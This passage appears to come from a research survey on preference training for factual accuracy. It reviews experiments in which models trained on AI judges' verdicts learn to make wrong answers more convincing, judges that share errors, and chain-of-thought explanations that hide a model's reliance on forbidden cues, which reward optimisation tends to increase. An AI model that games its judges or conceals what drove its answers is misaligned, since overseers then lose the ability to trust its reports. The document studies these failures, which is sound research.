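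The table shows the biography results and how often a GPT-4 judge preferred each model's answers to general instructions over those of the model trained only on instruction following.

| Training | Right claims | Wrong claims | Share right | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of human answers | 21.1 | 26.8 | 44.7% | 27.1% |
| + instruction-following pairs | 24.6 | 35.0 | 42.3% | 50% |
| + factuality pairs | 19.8 | 23.9 | 47.1% | 40.8% |
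| + both | 23.7 | 30.3 | 44.9% | 51.7% |
| FLAME: changed imitation stage + both | 25.9 | 28.5 | 47.9% | 51.2% |

Instruction-following pairs rewarded longer and more detailed answers, which contained more false claims. Factuality pairs alone reduced the false claims but improved helpfulness much less than instruction-following pairs. Training on both made the model as helpful as training on instruction-following pairs alone, and removed some of the extra false claims. Lin and colleagues used factuality pairs only for instructions that call for facts, and dropped any pair whose two responses differed too much in helpfulness.

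The last row also changes the imitation stage. For factual questions, the model learned from its own earlier answers instead of human-written ones, which may contain facts it doesn't know. The gain is modest, since more than half of the claims were still wrong. The pre-trained model, given five example biographies in its prompt, got 53.1% of its claims right, although it made far fewer of them.

### Does the improvement carry over?

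Tian and colleagues tested new people and new medical conditions, but the same kinds of question. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Under-Alignment*, trained models on about 2,700 pairs of biographies, which FactScore had labelled, and then tested them on other tasks. These are the results for DPO:

| Test | Llama-2 7B | Llama-3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 82.1% → 87.4% | 86.4% → 91.9% |
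| Open-ended questions | 60.4% → 62.4% | 69.1% → 72.3% |
| Short factual questions | 68.1% → 65.1% | 74.3% → 70.2% |
| Questions with a false premise | 23.0% → 36.2% | 82.9% → 56.0% |

Yuan and colleagues blame "under-alignment", meaning that training barely changed the model's behaviour outside biographies. Their evidence is that training changed the model's choice of word less than a third as often on open-ended questions as on biographies. This fits the small gains on open-ended questions but doesn't explain the 27-point fall on false premises, which is a large change in behaviour.

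They then added pairs about single facts, using claims the model judged inconsistently when asked repeatedly whether they were true. With these, the Llama-3 model scored 77.3% on short questions and 67.3% on false premises, but lost part of its gains on biographies and open-ended questions. Adding more biography pairs didn't help and made short answers worse.

*Mask-DPO* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) got better results with more varied training. Its pairs covered 2,682 topics, and a separate model marked each sentence as true or false. Ordinary DPO rewards every sentence in a winning response and punishes every sentence in a losing one, but this training ignored the false sentences in the winner and the true sentences in the loser. Llama 3.1 8B improved from 49% to 78% on new topics and from 30% to 39% on biographies, a task it had not trained on. A version of Tian and colleagues' method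 with FactScore labels reached 38% on biographies, so most of that gain did not depend on the new technique.

The variety of training questions seems to matter more than their number. With the same number of questions, the model scored 69% when the questions covered all the topics and 65% when they covered a third of them. Training on topics close to those in the test also worked better than training on distant ones (73% against 69%). Developers can therefore expect less improvement in domains far from the training topics. Gu and colleagues did not test short answers or false premises, where Yuan and colleagues had found the losses.

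### New facts or fewer guesses

A model can raise its share of correct claims by learning facts or by becoming more selective about which claims it makes. The gains reported here mostly come from selectivity. The training data did not include the test people and topics, so the pairs could not have taught the model facts about them. Confidence pairs add no outside facts even about the people in training, because the scores come only from what a language model already tends to answer.

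Training a model to be more selective can shorten its answers, but doesn't always. After training on confidence pairs, Llama-1 made about half as many claims in its biographies, with 3 fewer correct ones and 9 fewer wrong ones. When Tian and colleagues applied the same method to Llama-2-Chat, correct claims rose from 19.0 to 20.9 and wrong ones fell from 6.4 to 4.8, so the model seems to have replaced doubtful claims with ones it knew. In Gu and colleagues' biography test, wrong claims fell from 31.6 to 15.2 and correct ones from 16.8 to 12.2.

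Attempts to teach new facts through preferences made models less accurate. In a pilot study, Lin and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to prefer biographies written using retrieved documents over its own. The preferred biographies were 55% accurate and the model's own were 39% accurate, but after training the model's accuracy fell to 23.5% and its false claims per biography rose from 22.0 to 34.9. Gu and colleagues found that accuracy also fell, from 49% to 39%, when the preferred responses came from a prompt that included a reference document. Lin and colleagues suggest that the model learns to write details like those in the preferred responses without knowing the facts behind them.

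Gu and colleagues claim that their training changed the model's internal knowledge. They drew up to 256 answers to each question and kept the most factual one, scored by its share of correct sentences. If training had only made good answers more frequent, the original model should have caught up as the number of answers grew, but it reached 81% while the trained model reached 94%. The trained model may still only be more selective about what it states, because a cautious answer can score well without containing anything new. The model that graded these answers also supplied the training labels.

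Selectivity helps most where the model is unsure. In an example from Lin and colleagues, a model trained only on instruction following wrote a detailed biography of the little-known actress Marianne McAndrew that contained many errors, while the FLAME model wrote a shorter one with fewer. But if a model repeats a misconception in every sample, the agreement between samples makes it look like something the model knows, so training on pairs scored by confidence doesn't teach the model to drop it.

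## A model as the judge of its own answers

A developer can also ask a model whether its own answers are correct, and use these verdicts in place of human ratings in preference training. This needs neither raters nor an answer key, but the model must be better at recognising correct answers than at producing them. That is plausible for an equation, where anyone can test a solution by substituting it back in. It is less plausible for a date of birth, because a model that has learned the wrong date will probably also judge that date correct.

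### Training on the model's own verdicts

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, tested the method on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems with whole-number answers. The main model was Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba. Each round of training had four steps:

1. The model writes four answers to each of 128 problems.
2. The same model, acting as judge, reads each answer with its working and scores it from 0 to 1 without an answer key. An answer passes if it scores at least 0.5.
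3. For each problem, a program pairs an answer that passed with one that failed.
4. DPO trains the model to prefer the answer that passed.

Zhou then gave the model 1,319 new problems and compared its final answers with the correct ones. Zhou did not use the results in training or show them to the model or the judge.

On average over three runs, the judge passed 71.6% of the answers before training and 93.8% after it. Accuracy was 20.9% before and 20.2% after. When Zhou kept the original model as a fixed judge, it also passed far more of the wrong answers than before training, so the answers had become more convincing. The wrong answers that passed after training were shorter on average and neatly laid out, but their arithmetic was wrong. Wen and colleagues had found a similar rise in false positives with human raters.

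In a control experiment, Zhou rewarded answers for matching the correct number and kept everything else the same. Accuracy rose by 3 points, and the difference between pass rate and accuracy changed by less than 1 point. The judge's verdicts, not DPO alone, therefore caused the inflation.

Training on a model's own verdicts doesn't always produce this effect. With Google's Gemma-3-12B as both writer and judge, the pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points in three of five runs and did not rise in the other two. Accuracy stayed about the same in all five. The effect was also weaker with Llama 3.1 8B, which passed only 13% of its own wrong answers before training, so training had fewer errors to reward.

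### Other judges accept the same errors

If the trained model had only learned the quirks of one judge, a different judge should have caught its errors. Zhou had several other models judge the answers from before and after training. The last column shows how much more often each judge passed right answers than wrong ones.

| Judge | Wrong answers passed | Right minus wrong (points) |
|---|---|---|
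| Qwen3-4B (the writer itself) | 65% → 91% | 31 → 6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% → 57% | 27 → 8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% → 92% | 21 → 5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% → 77% | 38 → 17 |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma all pass it | 44% → 55% | 31 → 9 |

These figures come from the run with the smallest effect. The Llama judge was the hardest to fool, but it also became less useful because the share of right answers it passed fell from 75% to 65%.

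Requiring all three judges to agree helped less than it would have if their errors were independent. In that case, they would all have passed a wrong answer 0.906 × 0.568 × 0.918 = 47% of the time. They did so 55% of the time, hardly less often than the Llama judge alone. Zhou's proposed explanation is that each judge responds to how plausible an answer looks. If so, any voting rule in which an extra pass vote never hurts an answer will also favour plausible answers, and training makes the wrong answers more plausible. When Zhou used the unanimous verdict of three judges as the training reward, the share of wrong answers that all three passed rose from 41% to 73%. The share passed by Qwen3-14B, which was not used in that reward, rose from 56% to 85%.

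Model judges share errors even when nobody has trained a model against them. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested ten judges, made from five open models with two prompts each, on pairs of responses with a known better one. The average correlation between two judges' errors, ρ, was 0.21. The researchers convert this into a number of independent judges:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)·ρ) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.206) ≈ 3.5

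This is how many independent judges would estimate an average error rate equally precisely. It doesn't predict how often a majority vote is right.

Better judges shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from different companies, were each right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. All three were wrong 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be. A panel of six leading judges was equivalent to 1.9 independent judges, and adding weaker judges raised this to 3.8. The majority vote of the three leading judges alone was still more accurate, at 93.3% against 91.5% for the mixed panel of eleven. Diversity therefore makes a panel's agreement more informative, but doesn't necessarily make its verdicts more accurate.

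*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports correlated errors even between language models and a different kind of automatic judge. The researchers could not determine whether shared training, overly literal reading or disagreement among the human raters caused the correlation.

### Why low accuracy exposes a model

The difference between the pass rate and accuracy follows from the earlier formula for approval. Let a be the share of answers that are right, FPR the false-positive rate, and FNR the false-negative rate, meaning the share of right answers the judge fails. The pass rate is then a·(1 − FNR) + (1 − a)·FPR, and subtracting a gives

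gap = (1 − a)·FPR − a·FNR

Before training, a was 0.209, FPR was 0.651 and FNR was 0.036, so the gap was 0.791 × 0.651 − 0.209 × 0.036 = 0.507. This matches the measured difference between 71.6% and 20.9%. After training, the same calculation with a at 0.202, FPR at 0.906 and FNR at 0.035 gives 0.716. This is slightly below the measured average of 0.735 because the two error rates come from the single run with the smallest effect.

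The false-positive rate counts only for the share of answers that are wrong. A model that is right 20% of the time gives its judge four chances in five to pass a wrong answer, while one that is right 84% of the time gives it about one in six. Since FPR can't exceed 1, the gap can't exceed 1 − a. Zhou calls this a falsifiable bound, but it holds by arithmetic for every judge. The experimental finding is how close training came to it:

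| Model and task | Accuracy before training | Largest possible gap | Gap after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning suppressed | 20.9% | 79.1 points | 73.5 points |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning suppressed | 32.0% | 68.0 points | 62.0 points |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning allowed | 83.6% | 16.4 points | 8.6 points |
| Qwen3-4B, TruthfulQA | 89.3% | 10.7 points | −4.1 points |

Low accuracy also makes the training data worse. With the error rates from before training, about 72% of the answers that passed, and so could become winners, were wrong. If the model had been right 84% of the time and the judge had made errors at the same rates, only about 12% of the passing answers would have been wrong.

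### Solving the problem before judging

Zhou first told the judge to recompute the solution and reject the answer if unsure. The judge still passed 71.9% of the wrong answers. Zhou then required it to write down its own answer before comparing it with the one shown, and to pass only a match. This cut the share of wrong answers it passed to 1.2%, although the judge was the same model and could still see the answer it was judging. The judge's own answer was correct 97% of the time.

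The judge did equally well when it solved the problem without seeing the answer. On the full set of 1,319 problems, it passed about 1% of the wrong answers and 97% of the right ones. The model could therefore solve most of these problems (93%), but seeing a proposed answer made it more likely to accept that answer, an effect Zhou calls anchoring.

A judge that works independently passes a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake. Its false-positive rate is therefore at most its own error rate, which was 7% here. The judge that had merely been told to recompute passed about ten times as many wrong answers as this limit allows, so it can't have been working independently.

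The judge that solved problems without seeing the answer also resisted manipulation when its verdicts were used as the training reward. Over three runs, it passed none of about 380 wrong answers. However, the model's accuracy stayed essentially flat over two short rounds of training.

Part of the improvement may come from extra reasoning. In the Gemma experiment, the judge that scored a shown answer could write at most 256 tokens, while the judge that solved the problem first could write 2,048 and had its reasoning mode on. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of anchoring.

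A more important limitation is that the experiment doesn't test a judge that lacks the knowledge to solve the problems. Zhou lowered the writer's accuracy to about 20% on purpose, by switching off the model's reasoning and requiring a fixed answer format. With reasoning allowed, the same model got 84% right on a related set of problems, so the judge could solve most of the problems that the writer got wrong. The experiment is still a fair test of whether a judge uses the knowledge it has.

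An experiment on programming comes closer to that case. Qwen3-1.7B, with reasoning on, wrote 16 programs for each of 120 recent problems, and about 27% of the programs passed the hidden tests. Zhou then selected the program that the judge rated highest, which optimizes for the judge's approval without any training. When Qwen3-1.7B judged its own programs, the gap between its approval and the true pass rate rose from 20 to 59 points as the number of programs to choose from grew from 1 to 16. Requiring the judge to write its own solution first reduced the gap at 16 programs from 38 to 23 points for Qwen3-8B, but increased it from 59 to 64 points for Qwen3-1.7B, whose own solutions were mostly wrong.

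### When the judge cannot solve the problem

Zhou's limit gives the largest possible false-positive rate, but not the point at which a judge's verdicts stop favouring right answers. A small calculation, which is not from Zhou's paper, gives that point under four assumptions:

- Every question has one correct answer, and it is clear whether two answers match.
- The judge works out its own answer without being influenced by the one it is judging, and passes only a match.
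- The judge solves a share s of the questions, and is equally likely to solve a question whether the answer it is judging is right or wrong.
- When the judge makes a mistake, its wrong answer matches a wrong answer it is shown with probability c. (This c is unrelated to the share of votes for which the same letter stood earlier.)

The judge passes a right answer whenever it solves the question, so it passes a share s of them. It passes a wrong answer only if it fails to solve the question and makes the same mistake, which has probability (1 − s)·c. The verdicts carry no information about truth when these are equal:

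s = (1 − s)·c, which gives s = c / (1 + c)

Below this threshold, the judge approves wrong answers more often than right ones, and training on its verdicts makes the model less accurate.

Preference training also depends on how often the right answer wins when the judge compares it with a wrong answer to the same question. The judge has only one answer of its own, so it can pass at most one of the two. If it passes neither, the pair has no winner. Among pairs with a winner, the right answer wins with probability s / (s + (1 − s)·c).

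| Questions the judge solves (s) | Chance of the same mistake (c) | Right answers passed | Wrong answers passed | Right answer wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 93% | 0.1 | 93% | 0.7% | 99% |
| 20% | 0.1 | 20% | 8% | 71% |
| 20% | 1/3 | 20% | 27% | 43% |

The second judge marks most right answers wrong, but its judgments are still useful because its mistakes vary so much that they rarely coincide. The third row describes four-option questions and a judge that, when it errs, picks at random among the three wrong options. The threshold is then (1/3) / (4/3) = 25%, the accuracy of random guessing. When errors are spread randomly, any judge that does better than guessing gives a useful signal.

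Training can raise c, because a model gets more approval for wrong answers that its judge would also give. At worst, c is 1 and the threshold is 50%, so a judge that solves more than half the questions keeps favouring right answers, however the model changes. As with weak supervisors, the judge has to pass the threshold on each kind of question separately.

### How often the judge makes the same mistake

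Different models make the same mistakes much more often than they would by guessing at random. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. With c at 0.6, the threshold rises from 25% to 37.5%. More accurate models shared errors more often, even when they had different designs and came from different companies.

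Kim and colleagues then graded other models using one model's answers as the answer key, as a judge would if it solved every question itself. This judge overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company, because it marked shared mistakes as correct. It understated the accuracy of stronger models because it marked their correct answers wrong whenever its own were wrong. Training on these grades would penalise a model for correctly answering questions that the judge got wrong.

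When a model judges its own answers, c is likely to be higher still, because the same model produces both the answer being judged and the answer it is compared with. Suppose a model gives the right date for an event 20% of the time, one popular wrong date 70% of the time, and various other dates 10% of the time. Its wrong answers are then the popular date 7 times out of 8, whether it is answering or judging. The probability that two wrong answers match is about (7/8)² = 0.77, which puts the threshold at 43%. The model is right only 20% of the time, so as a judge it passes 20% of the right answers and 61% of the wrong ones. If the wrong answers were instead spread evenly over ten dates, c would be 0.1, as in the second row of the table.

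In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured this on questions about medical images, which are hard for the models they tested. They asked six models to re-solve questions that each model had already answered wrongly, without showing them the earlier answers. In 79% of cases, the new answer was the same as the original mistake or compatible with it. Solving first and comparing answers would therefore have led the models to accept more wrong answers than the 71% they accepted on average when they judged the answers directly.

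The models were also more lenient towards their own answers. Jin and colleagues showed each model wrong answers from all six models, without saying which model had written each one. After adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each writer's errors were, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher if the judge had written it. When the researchers let models revise their answers over five turns using their own verdicts, between 67% and 96% of the initially wrong answers, depending on the dataset, ended up wrong but accepted by the model. At most 6% ended up correct.

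Models also have difficulty directly recognising errors that they make consistently. Tan and colleagues asked models whether their own answers were true and used the probability of "true" as a score. This score ranked right answers above wrong ones 67–85% of the time when the errors varied between samples, but only 53–75% when the model repeated the same error in every sample.

Tan and colleagues' finding about repeated errors suggests that a judge from another family may have a lower c. Kim and colleagues' figure is less encouraging, but their questions had only three wrong options, and mistakes have more room to differ on open questions. Jin and colleagues got better verdicts from the same model by changing the task. When the model's second attempt disagreed with its first, they turned the disagreement into a narrow question about the image, which a fresh copy of the model answered without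 seeing either attempt. In a first test, this caught 24% of the wrong answers the model had accepted, but it also withdrew approval from 12% of the right ones. The method needs a source to inspect, such as an image, and a model recalling a date from memory has none.

### Tasks where self-judging works

*Self Rewarding Self Improving* (Simonds, Lopez and colleagues, 2025) reports that models can improve when trained on their own judgments of their answers. One task was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target, such as making 19 from 2, 3, 5 and 7. A judge can check an answer like 7 × 3 − 2 by doing the arithmetic, which is much easier than finding the answer. The researchers trained Qwen 2.5 7B with four sets of instructions for the judge. With the most explicit set, the model improved by about 20% over its starting point, as much as when a program checked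 the answers. With the other three, the model found ways to get wrong answers accepted, and its rewards stopped tracking its real performance.

The researchers also tried integration problems. On a simple set, the judge passed about 10% of wrong answers and failed about 10% of right ones, and the model still improved. By the earlier formula for approval, each extra point of accuracy adds 0.8 points to such a judge's pass rate, which is a strong signal. The judge's false-positive rate rose gradually during training. In another experiment, GPT-4o judged a model that was better at integration than it was. GPT-4o scored 42% on a university integration contest, and the model it judged improved from 50% to 67%. The contest has only 20 problems, so the exact figures are uncertain.

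This last result is easier to explain because GPT-4o did not have to solve each problem before judging it. It could check an integral by differentiating it, which is usually far easier than finding it. Simonds and colleagues also kept the judge fixed and showed it only the final answer, which left less room for persuasion. Their evidence is good for tasks where checking is much easier than solving, but little of it applies to factual claims that a judge can only check by remembering the same fact.

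*SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested whether 16 models with up to 14 billion parameters could tell correct answers from incorrect ones when they were also given the correct answer. The best model agreed with the answer key 89.55% of the time, and one with 3.8 billion parameters reached 88.22%. These results show that small models can compare two answers, which is the second half of solving first and then judging. They don't show that small models can work out the correct answer themselves.

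### Recognising an answer the judge could not have given

A judge that compares two complete responses may recognise the better one even if it couldn't have written it. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) tested whether models judge other models' responses more accurately on questions they can answer themselves. Its comparison of eleven models across whole datasets was inconclusive.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, tested a model's judgment of its own answers question by question. They had a model insert an error into strong responses to difficult prompts, mostly about programming and mathematics. In one case, a command that deletes inactive accounts became one that deletes all accounts. Qwen3-8B then tried to repair each response twice, once with feedback explaining the error and once without. The researchers kept only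 the cases in which the attempt with feedback succeeded and the other failed, so that one response in each pair was clearly better.

Gemini 3 Flash, a more capable model from Google, judged these pairs without seeing the feedback. It chose the repaired response 87.7% of the time when it could also repair the error unaided, and 72.2% of the time when it needed feedback to do so. Models therefore judge worse on problems they cannot solve, though the comparison doesn't separate the judge's competence from the difficulty of the error, since an error that is hard to repair may be hard for anyone to notice. A model also labeled which repairs had succeeded, and its labels agreed well with those of human annotators on a sample.

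The 72.2% is a problem for the solve-first approach. On errors that Gemini 3 Flash could not repair alone, a rule that passes only responses matching the model's own solution would have rejected nearly every correct repair. When the model compared the two responses side by side, it chose the right one in most cases. Solving first protects a judge from persuasive errors, but it also makes the judge reject correct answers that it could have recognised but would not have found.

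That ability was weaker when a model judged its own work. On pairs written by Qwen3-8B, the model itself chose the repaired response 67.6% of the time, while the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro chose it 80.8% of the time. Gemini 3 Flash, judging pairs that it had written and could repair only with feedback, chose correctly 54.4% of the time, counting ties as errors. Don-Yehiya and colleagues did not train any model on these verdicts. In Zhou's experiments, a judge that scored the answers it was shown became much worse at distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones once training had optimised the answers for that judge's scores.

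Some tasks have no correct answer for the judge to work out before comparing responses. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, trained a small Google model to argue about moral dilemmas from novels. For each dilemma, the model wrote eight arguments, compared them in pairs and received a reward based on its own preferences. Afterwards it was more decisive. When the researchers reversed the order of the options in ambiguous scenarios, its choice changed 6.6% of the time, down from 14.3% before training. But on a test that asks for the moral of a fable, the only one of their tests with clearly correct answers, its accuracy fell from 56.5% to 53.4%. The model also became slightly more likely to accept a questionable framing from the user, although it was never asked to agree with anyone during training.

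## Rewarding an answer and its explanation together

A judge who cannot check an answer may look at the explanation instead. Language models often write out steps of reasoning before they answer (a chain of thought), and sensible steps make the answer easier to trust. These steps help the judge only if they faithfully reflect what led the model to the answer. But preference training usually gives the answer and its explanation a single score, and whoever supplies that score sees only the text.

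### Maths problems with the solution attached

Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025), in *Truthful or Fabricated?*, built two settings in which an outsider can tell what a model relied on. Each prompt contains a cue that points towards the answer the reward model prefers, and an instruction not to use that cue.

In the Math Book setting, the model solves a multiple-choice algebra problem. The prompt includes a "math book" of three problems with solutions to two of them, including the one the model has to solve. The instruction forbids the model to use the solutions. In BiasQA, the model chooses a male or female pronoun to fill a gap in a sentence about, say, a client and a toolmaker. The cue is the profession, and the instruction tells the model not to rely on gender stereotypes about jobs. These sentences have no correct answer, so the researchers measured how often the model chose the stereotypical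 pronoun.

To measure reliance on the cue, the researchers ran every question again without it, replacing the solution with one to an unrelated problem, or the word "toolmaker" with "person". If the explanations were faithful, the number that openly based the answer on the cue would be similar to the number of answers the cue affected. Llama 3.1 8B got 74.8% of the maths problems right with the solution in the prompt and 56.7% without it, but only 1.6% of its responses openly based the answer on that solution. So the model relied on the forbidden solution, and mostly left this out of its explanations, before the researchers had trained it on any rewards.

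A larger Llama model identified the admissions. Its labels matched the researchers' 95% of the time for Math Book but 79% for BiasQA, so the BiasQA admission rates are less reliable.

The researchers took two existing reward models, one with 27 billion parameters and one with 8 billion. To see what the larger one preferred, they had another model write three responses to each of 200 problems: a wrong answer, a right answer that admitted using the book, and a right answer that didn't. Right answers generally scored higher than wrong ones. When the prompt forbade using the book, right answers scored lower if they admitted using it. Without that rule, right answers scored highly with or without an admission. It's reasonable to mark down a response that breaks a rule, but the reward model could detect the breach only when the response admitted it.

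### Selecting and training on the joint score

Ferreira and colleagues first optimised for the reward model without training by keeping the highest-scoring of up to 16 responses to each question. The table shows their results with the larger reward model.

| | One response | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Math Book: right answers, solution in prompt | 75.2% | 93.6% |
| Math Book: right answers, solution removed | 56.4% | 78.6% |
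| Math Book: admissions, solution in prompt | 2.7% | 1.7% |
| BiasQA: stereotypical answers, profession in prompt | 56.7% | 72.4% |
| BiasQA: stereotypical answers, profession removed | 49.1% | 51.5% |
| BiasQA: admissions, profession in prompt | 23.3% | 30.3% |

In Math Book, accuracy rose by 18 points while admissions fell, but I don't think these changes establish that the model learned to hide its source. Selection raised accuracy even more when the solution was absent, and the gap between the two conditions shrank from 18.8 points to 15.0, so the rise doesn't show heavier use of the book. The fall in admissions is also small compared with the variation between the three runs (a standard deviation of 0.6 points before selection and 0.8 after). After selection, the book still raised accuracy by 15 points, while the model admitted using it in fewer than 2% of its explanations.

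BiasQA is better evidence that selection makes things worse. The profession's effect on the answers grew from 7.6 to 20.9 points, while admissions rose by only 7 points.

Ferreira and colleagues then used the same reward models to train with DPO. For each prompt, they sampled ten responses and paired the highest-scoring with the lowest-scoring. The cue's effect on the answers increased in seven of eight comparisons, which covered both settings, both reward models and two ways of sampling responses. In Math Book, for example, the effect rose from 18.1 to 23.9 points with the larger reward model, while admissions rose from 1.6% to 4.3%.

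They also counted unfaithful explanations question by question. They classed an explanation as unfaithful if the model gave the answer the cue pointed to, did not acknowledge using the cue, and gave a different answer without it. DPO increased the share of these explanations in six of the eight comparisons. Both exceptions were in BiasQA with the smaller reward model, so the damage depends partly on which responses the reward model scores highly.

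### One text, two causes

The experiments involve two reward models and two tasks, but the problem is more general. Suppose a prompt asks when two trains that leave every 16 and 17 minutes will next leave together. One language model multiplies 16 by 17 and gets 272. Another takes 272 from the book and then writes out the same multiplication, word for word. A reward model computes its score from the prompt x and the text y, so both responses get the same r(x, y). Their entries in a DPO dataset would also be identical.

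The same holds for whole models. Training maximises the average reward

J = Σ P(y | x) · r(x, y), summed over all texts y

and J depends on a model only through the probabilities P(y | x) of its texts. Two models that write the same texts equally often get the same J, even if one solves the problems and the other copies the solutions. The joint score therefore leaves faithfulness unidentified, because no amount of such scoring could separate the two models. The two reporters in the vault example posed the same difficulty for factual correctness.

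Penalising rule-breaking doesn't help if the judge can only penalise it when the model admits it. Suppose the judge gives 1 point for a right answer and subtracts p points when the explanation admits using the book. Suppose also that the model is right 56% of the time when it works alone and always right when it copies from the book.

| What the model does | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Solves the problem without the book | 0.56 |
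| Uses the book and admits it | 1 − p |
| Uses the book and presents a calculation | 1 |

If p is above 0.44, working alone earns more than using the book openly. But using the book secretly earns the most at every value of p, so a stricter judge eliminates admissions of using the book but not the copying itself.

There are three partly convincing replies to this argument. The first is that a model often needs its written steps to reach the answer. If the problem is too hard without them, the steps help produce the answer, so the explanation is at least partly faithful. This reply is weakest when the model can get the answer another way, such as from a solution in the prompt or a date it has memorised.

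Another possibility is that training favours faithful explanations even though the reward doesn't, for instance because describing the steps actually taken is easier than inventing others. The argument doesn't rule this out, but Llama's explanations in Math Book were already unfaithful before the researchers trained it.

Models that write the same text for one prompt may behave differently on another. A model that copied 272 will probably do worse once the solution is removed. The score for a single response doesn't capture this difference, but a developer can look for it.

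### Adding a counterfactual test

Ferreira and colleagues tried this remedy. For each response, they also sampled a response to the same prompt without the cue. If the two answers differed, they added a sentence to the original response stating that the model had used the solutions or, in BiasQA, stereotypes. The reward model then scored the response with that sentence included. A stricter version added the sentence only if the cue also favoured the original answer and not the other one. Only the stricter version needs an answer key.

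With best-of-16 selection and the larger reward model, the strict version cut Math Book accuracy from 93.6% to 87.5%. Accuracy was 78.6% without the solution in the prompt, so the strict version removed 41% of the advantage the book had given. In BiasQA, it removed 71% of the effect of the profession. The simple version removed 9% in Math Book and 32% in BiasQA. Adding the sentence to every response regardless of the test had little effect, so the improvement came from the test result, not the wording.

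The results were more uneven after DPO. The table shows the share of unfaithful explanations, counting the majority answer across 16 samples as the model's answer to each question.

| Setting and reward model | Before DPO | Ordinary DPO | Simple test | Strict test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math Book, 8B | 27.2% | 34.0% | 33.6% | 31.6% |
| Math Book, 27B | 27.2% | 33.9% | 35.2% | 32.5% |
| BiasQA, 8B | 14.1% | 9.8% | 2.4% | 3.9% |
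| BiasQA, 27B | 14.1% | 25.0% | 7.5% | 11.7% |

In BiasQA, the test more than halved the share of unfaithful explanations that ordinary DPO produced. In Math Book, the test barely helped, and the trained models were still less faithful than the original model by this count.

One reason may be that the test depends only on final answers. If the model solves a problem without the book 60% of the time, a right answer to that problem gets the added sentence 40% of the time, whether the model worked it out or copied it. The test therefore can't distinguish an honest solution from a copied one to the same problem. It can distinguish problems the model can solve alone from those it can't, because a right answer to a problem far beyond the model will almost always get the sentence.

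This fits what happened to the selected responses. In Math Book, the strict test reduced the model's use of the book, but admissions stayed at 1.8%. After DPO in BiasQA, however, the test raised admissions in some comparisons, for example from 25.8% to 31.2% with the larger reward model and the simple version.

The remedy also needs a cue that the developer knows about and can remove. Ferreira and colleagues call the need for good counterfactuals a core challenge, and suggest that one language model could look for suspicious features in a prompt and another could rewrite them. This might work for influences in the prompt, but when a model repeats a misconception learned in pre-training, the prompt contains nothing to remove.

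### How often faithful explanations accompany right answers

A joint score might still favour faithful explanations by accident if they tended to accompany right answers and the judge could recognise right answers. Data from *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) allow a rough estimate. Four models answered questions on logic, mathematics, biology and popular misconceptions and explained their answers. Two specialists labelled each explanation as faithful or unfaithful.

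The two specialists could not see inside the models, so they looked for visible signs that an explanation was unfaithful. Some signs suggested that the model had settled on an answer first and justified it afterwards. Others were breaks in the reasoning, such as skipped steps or steps unrelated to the conclusion. The specialists agreed closely after discussing their disagreements. But their labels measure only whether an explanation looks faithful to a careful reader, so a copied answer with a flawless calculation would pass.

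| | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 605 | 185 |
| Wrong answer | 189 | 204 |

Right answers had faithful explanations 77% of the time, and wrong answers 48% of the time. The following calculation is only an illustration, and Shen and colleagues did not make it. Suppose a developer pairs right answers at random with wrong ones, and the judge always prefers the right answer. The chance that the winner is faithful and the loser unfaithful is

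605/790 × 204/393 ≈ 40%

The chance of the reverse is 185/790 × 189/393 ≈ 11%. In the remaining 49% of pairs, the explanations are both faithful or both unfaithful, so neither kind has an advantage. The net advantage for faithful explanations is the difference between 40% and 11%, which is 28.5 points before rounding.

If the judge picks the wrong answer in a share e of pairs, whatever the explanations are like, those pairs pull in the opposite direction, and the net pull becomes

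28.5 × (1 − 2e) points

It is 17.1 points if the judge errs in 20% of pairs, 5.7 points at 40%, and zero at 50%. A judge below the competence threshold favours wrong answers and would push the model towards unfaithful explanations.

Real judges probably do worse than this formula implies, because their errors depend on the explanation. A faithful explanation of a wrong answer tends to expose the mistake, while an invented one may hide it. Suppose the judge errs in 10% of the pairs in which the wrong answer has a faithful explanation, and in 40% of those in which it has an unfaithful one. The judge is then right in about 74% of all pairs, but the net pull is

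39.8 × (1 − 0.8) − 11.3 × (1 − 0.2) ≈ −1 point

So a judge who is right three times in four could provide no incentive for faithful explanations. The estimate also assumes that responses are paired at random, whereas the two responses in a real preference pair answer the same question.

The outcome also depends on the subject. Shen and colleagues conclude that models tend to invent misleading explanations when they lack knowledge. Their strongest evidence is from biology, where 20% of explanations were unfaithful on familiar kinds of question and 74% on unfamiliar ones. The comparison between subjects is weaker than they suggest, because their counts imply that 54% of wrong answers to the biology and misconception questions had unfaithful explanations, compared with 49% in logic and mathematics.

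A developer could also ask another language model to detect unfaithful explanations directly. This was the best automatic method that Shen and colleagues tried, but it did worse on explanations from stronger models. Its average F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, was about 74 for explanations by Llama 3.1 8B and 47 for those by Gemini 2.5 Flash. The score fell partly because Gemini wrote fewer unfaithful explanations, which lowers the F1 score even for random guessing (from about 40 to 23). Shen and colleagues suggest that more capable models also write more plausible explanations, which are harder to fault.

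### Training on measures of faithfulness

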